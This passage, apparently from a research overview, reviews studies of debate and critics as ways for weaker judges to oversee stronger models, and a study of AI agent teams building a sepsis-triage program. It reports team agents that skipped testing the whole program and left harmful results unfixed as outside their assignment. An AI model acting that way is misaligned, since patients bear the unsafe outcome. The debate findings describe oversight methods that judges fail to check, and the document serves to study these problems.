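Replacing the final judgment with a fixed rule can reduce accuracy. Xu tried a rule that combined labels for each part of a claim, such as "supported" or "mixed". On claims with one-sided evidence, the rule was 39% accurate, compared with 78% for the panel of models. It had no way to weight the parts by their importance to the claim. A list of evidence for and against a claim is therefore an exact split only if the combining rule also accounts for relevance and importance.

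These rates measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, which are open to dispute. Xu began an audit with two human reviewers but did not complete it. In a trial round of 20 claims, one reviewer marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common.

### When a critic helps the judge

Whether a critic helps a judge in practice depends on the critic, the judge and what the judge does with the criticism.

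In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for its own answer without an opponent. Verdicts were less accurate with debate in 11 of 16 conditions, more accurate in one, and not clearly different in four. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, usually worked at least as well as either method.

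Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. In one set of programming debates, the judge recognised this only 11% of the time, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident opponents who answer each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right.

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped some pairs of models. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

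In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For a program, the critic might provide an input that made it fail, and the judge could work through that input without reviewing the rest of the code. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them. In one of these pairs, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate.

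Further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, which resembles cross-examination more than a long debate.

The two studies used different models, problems and measures, so we can't tell from them why their results conflict. The change in format alone probably doesn't explain it, since the earlier study also included debates about a single solution, and most of those did worse than consultancy. The later explanation, that a critic must know more than the judge and the judge must check the critic's claims, is plausible but rests on five pairs of models. Neither study trained the debaters, and when Guan and Hou tried this with small models, they found no clear improvement.

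### Problems that belong to nobody

Splitting work among agents can leave a question unaddressed even when every agent does its part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, a manager divided a software project into eight modules and assigned each to a different agent.

One project was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

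Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. The gap did not always grow with capability. On a second project, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

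Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, and less likely to fix a harmful result if they found one. Some decided fixing it was outside their assignment. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. This is strong evidence that neglected responsibility explains much of the gap on this project, although the analysis relied on another model to interpret the transcripts. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

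The manager's split covered the modules but not whether they were safe together. Eight working modules can still make an unsafe program, so the split was not exact for the most important claim, that the whole program was safe. The team often came closer to the single agent's choice when one agent, the safety lead, was responsible for that question and allowed to change any part of the program. The most reliable remedy was to have a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before work began.

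The document worked differently from the safety lead. It seems to have made agents' decisions within each module more cautious, but it did not make them test the sepsis program more often.

Less specific remedies were unreliable. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis project. Having agents review one another's modules did not close it either, even when they were instructed to consider the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others.
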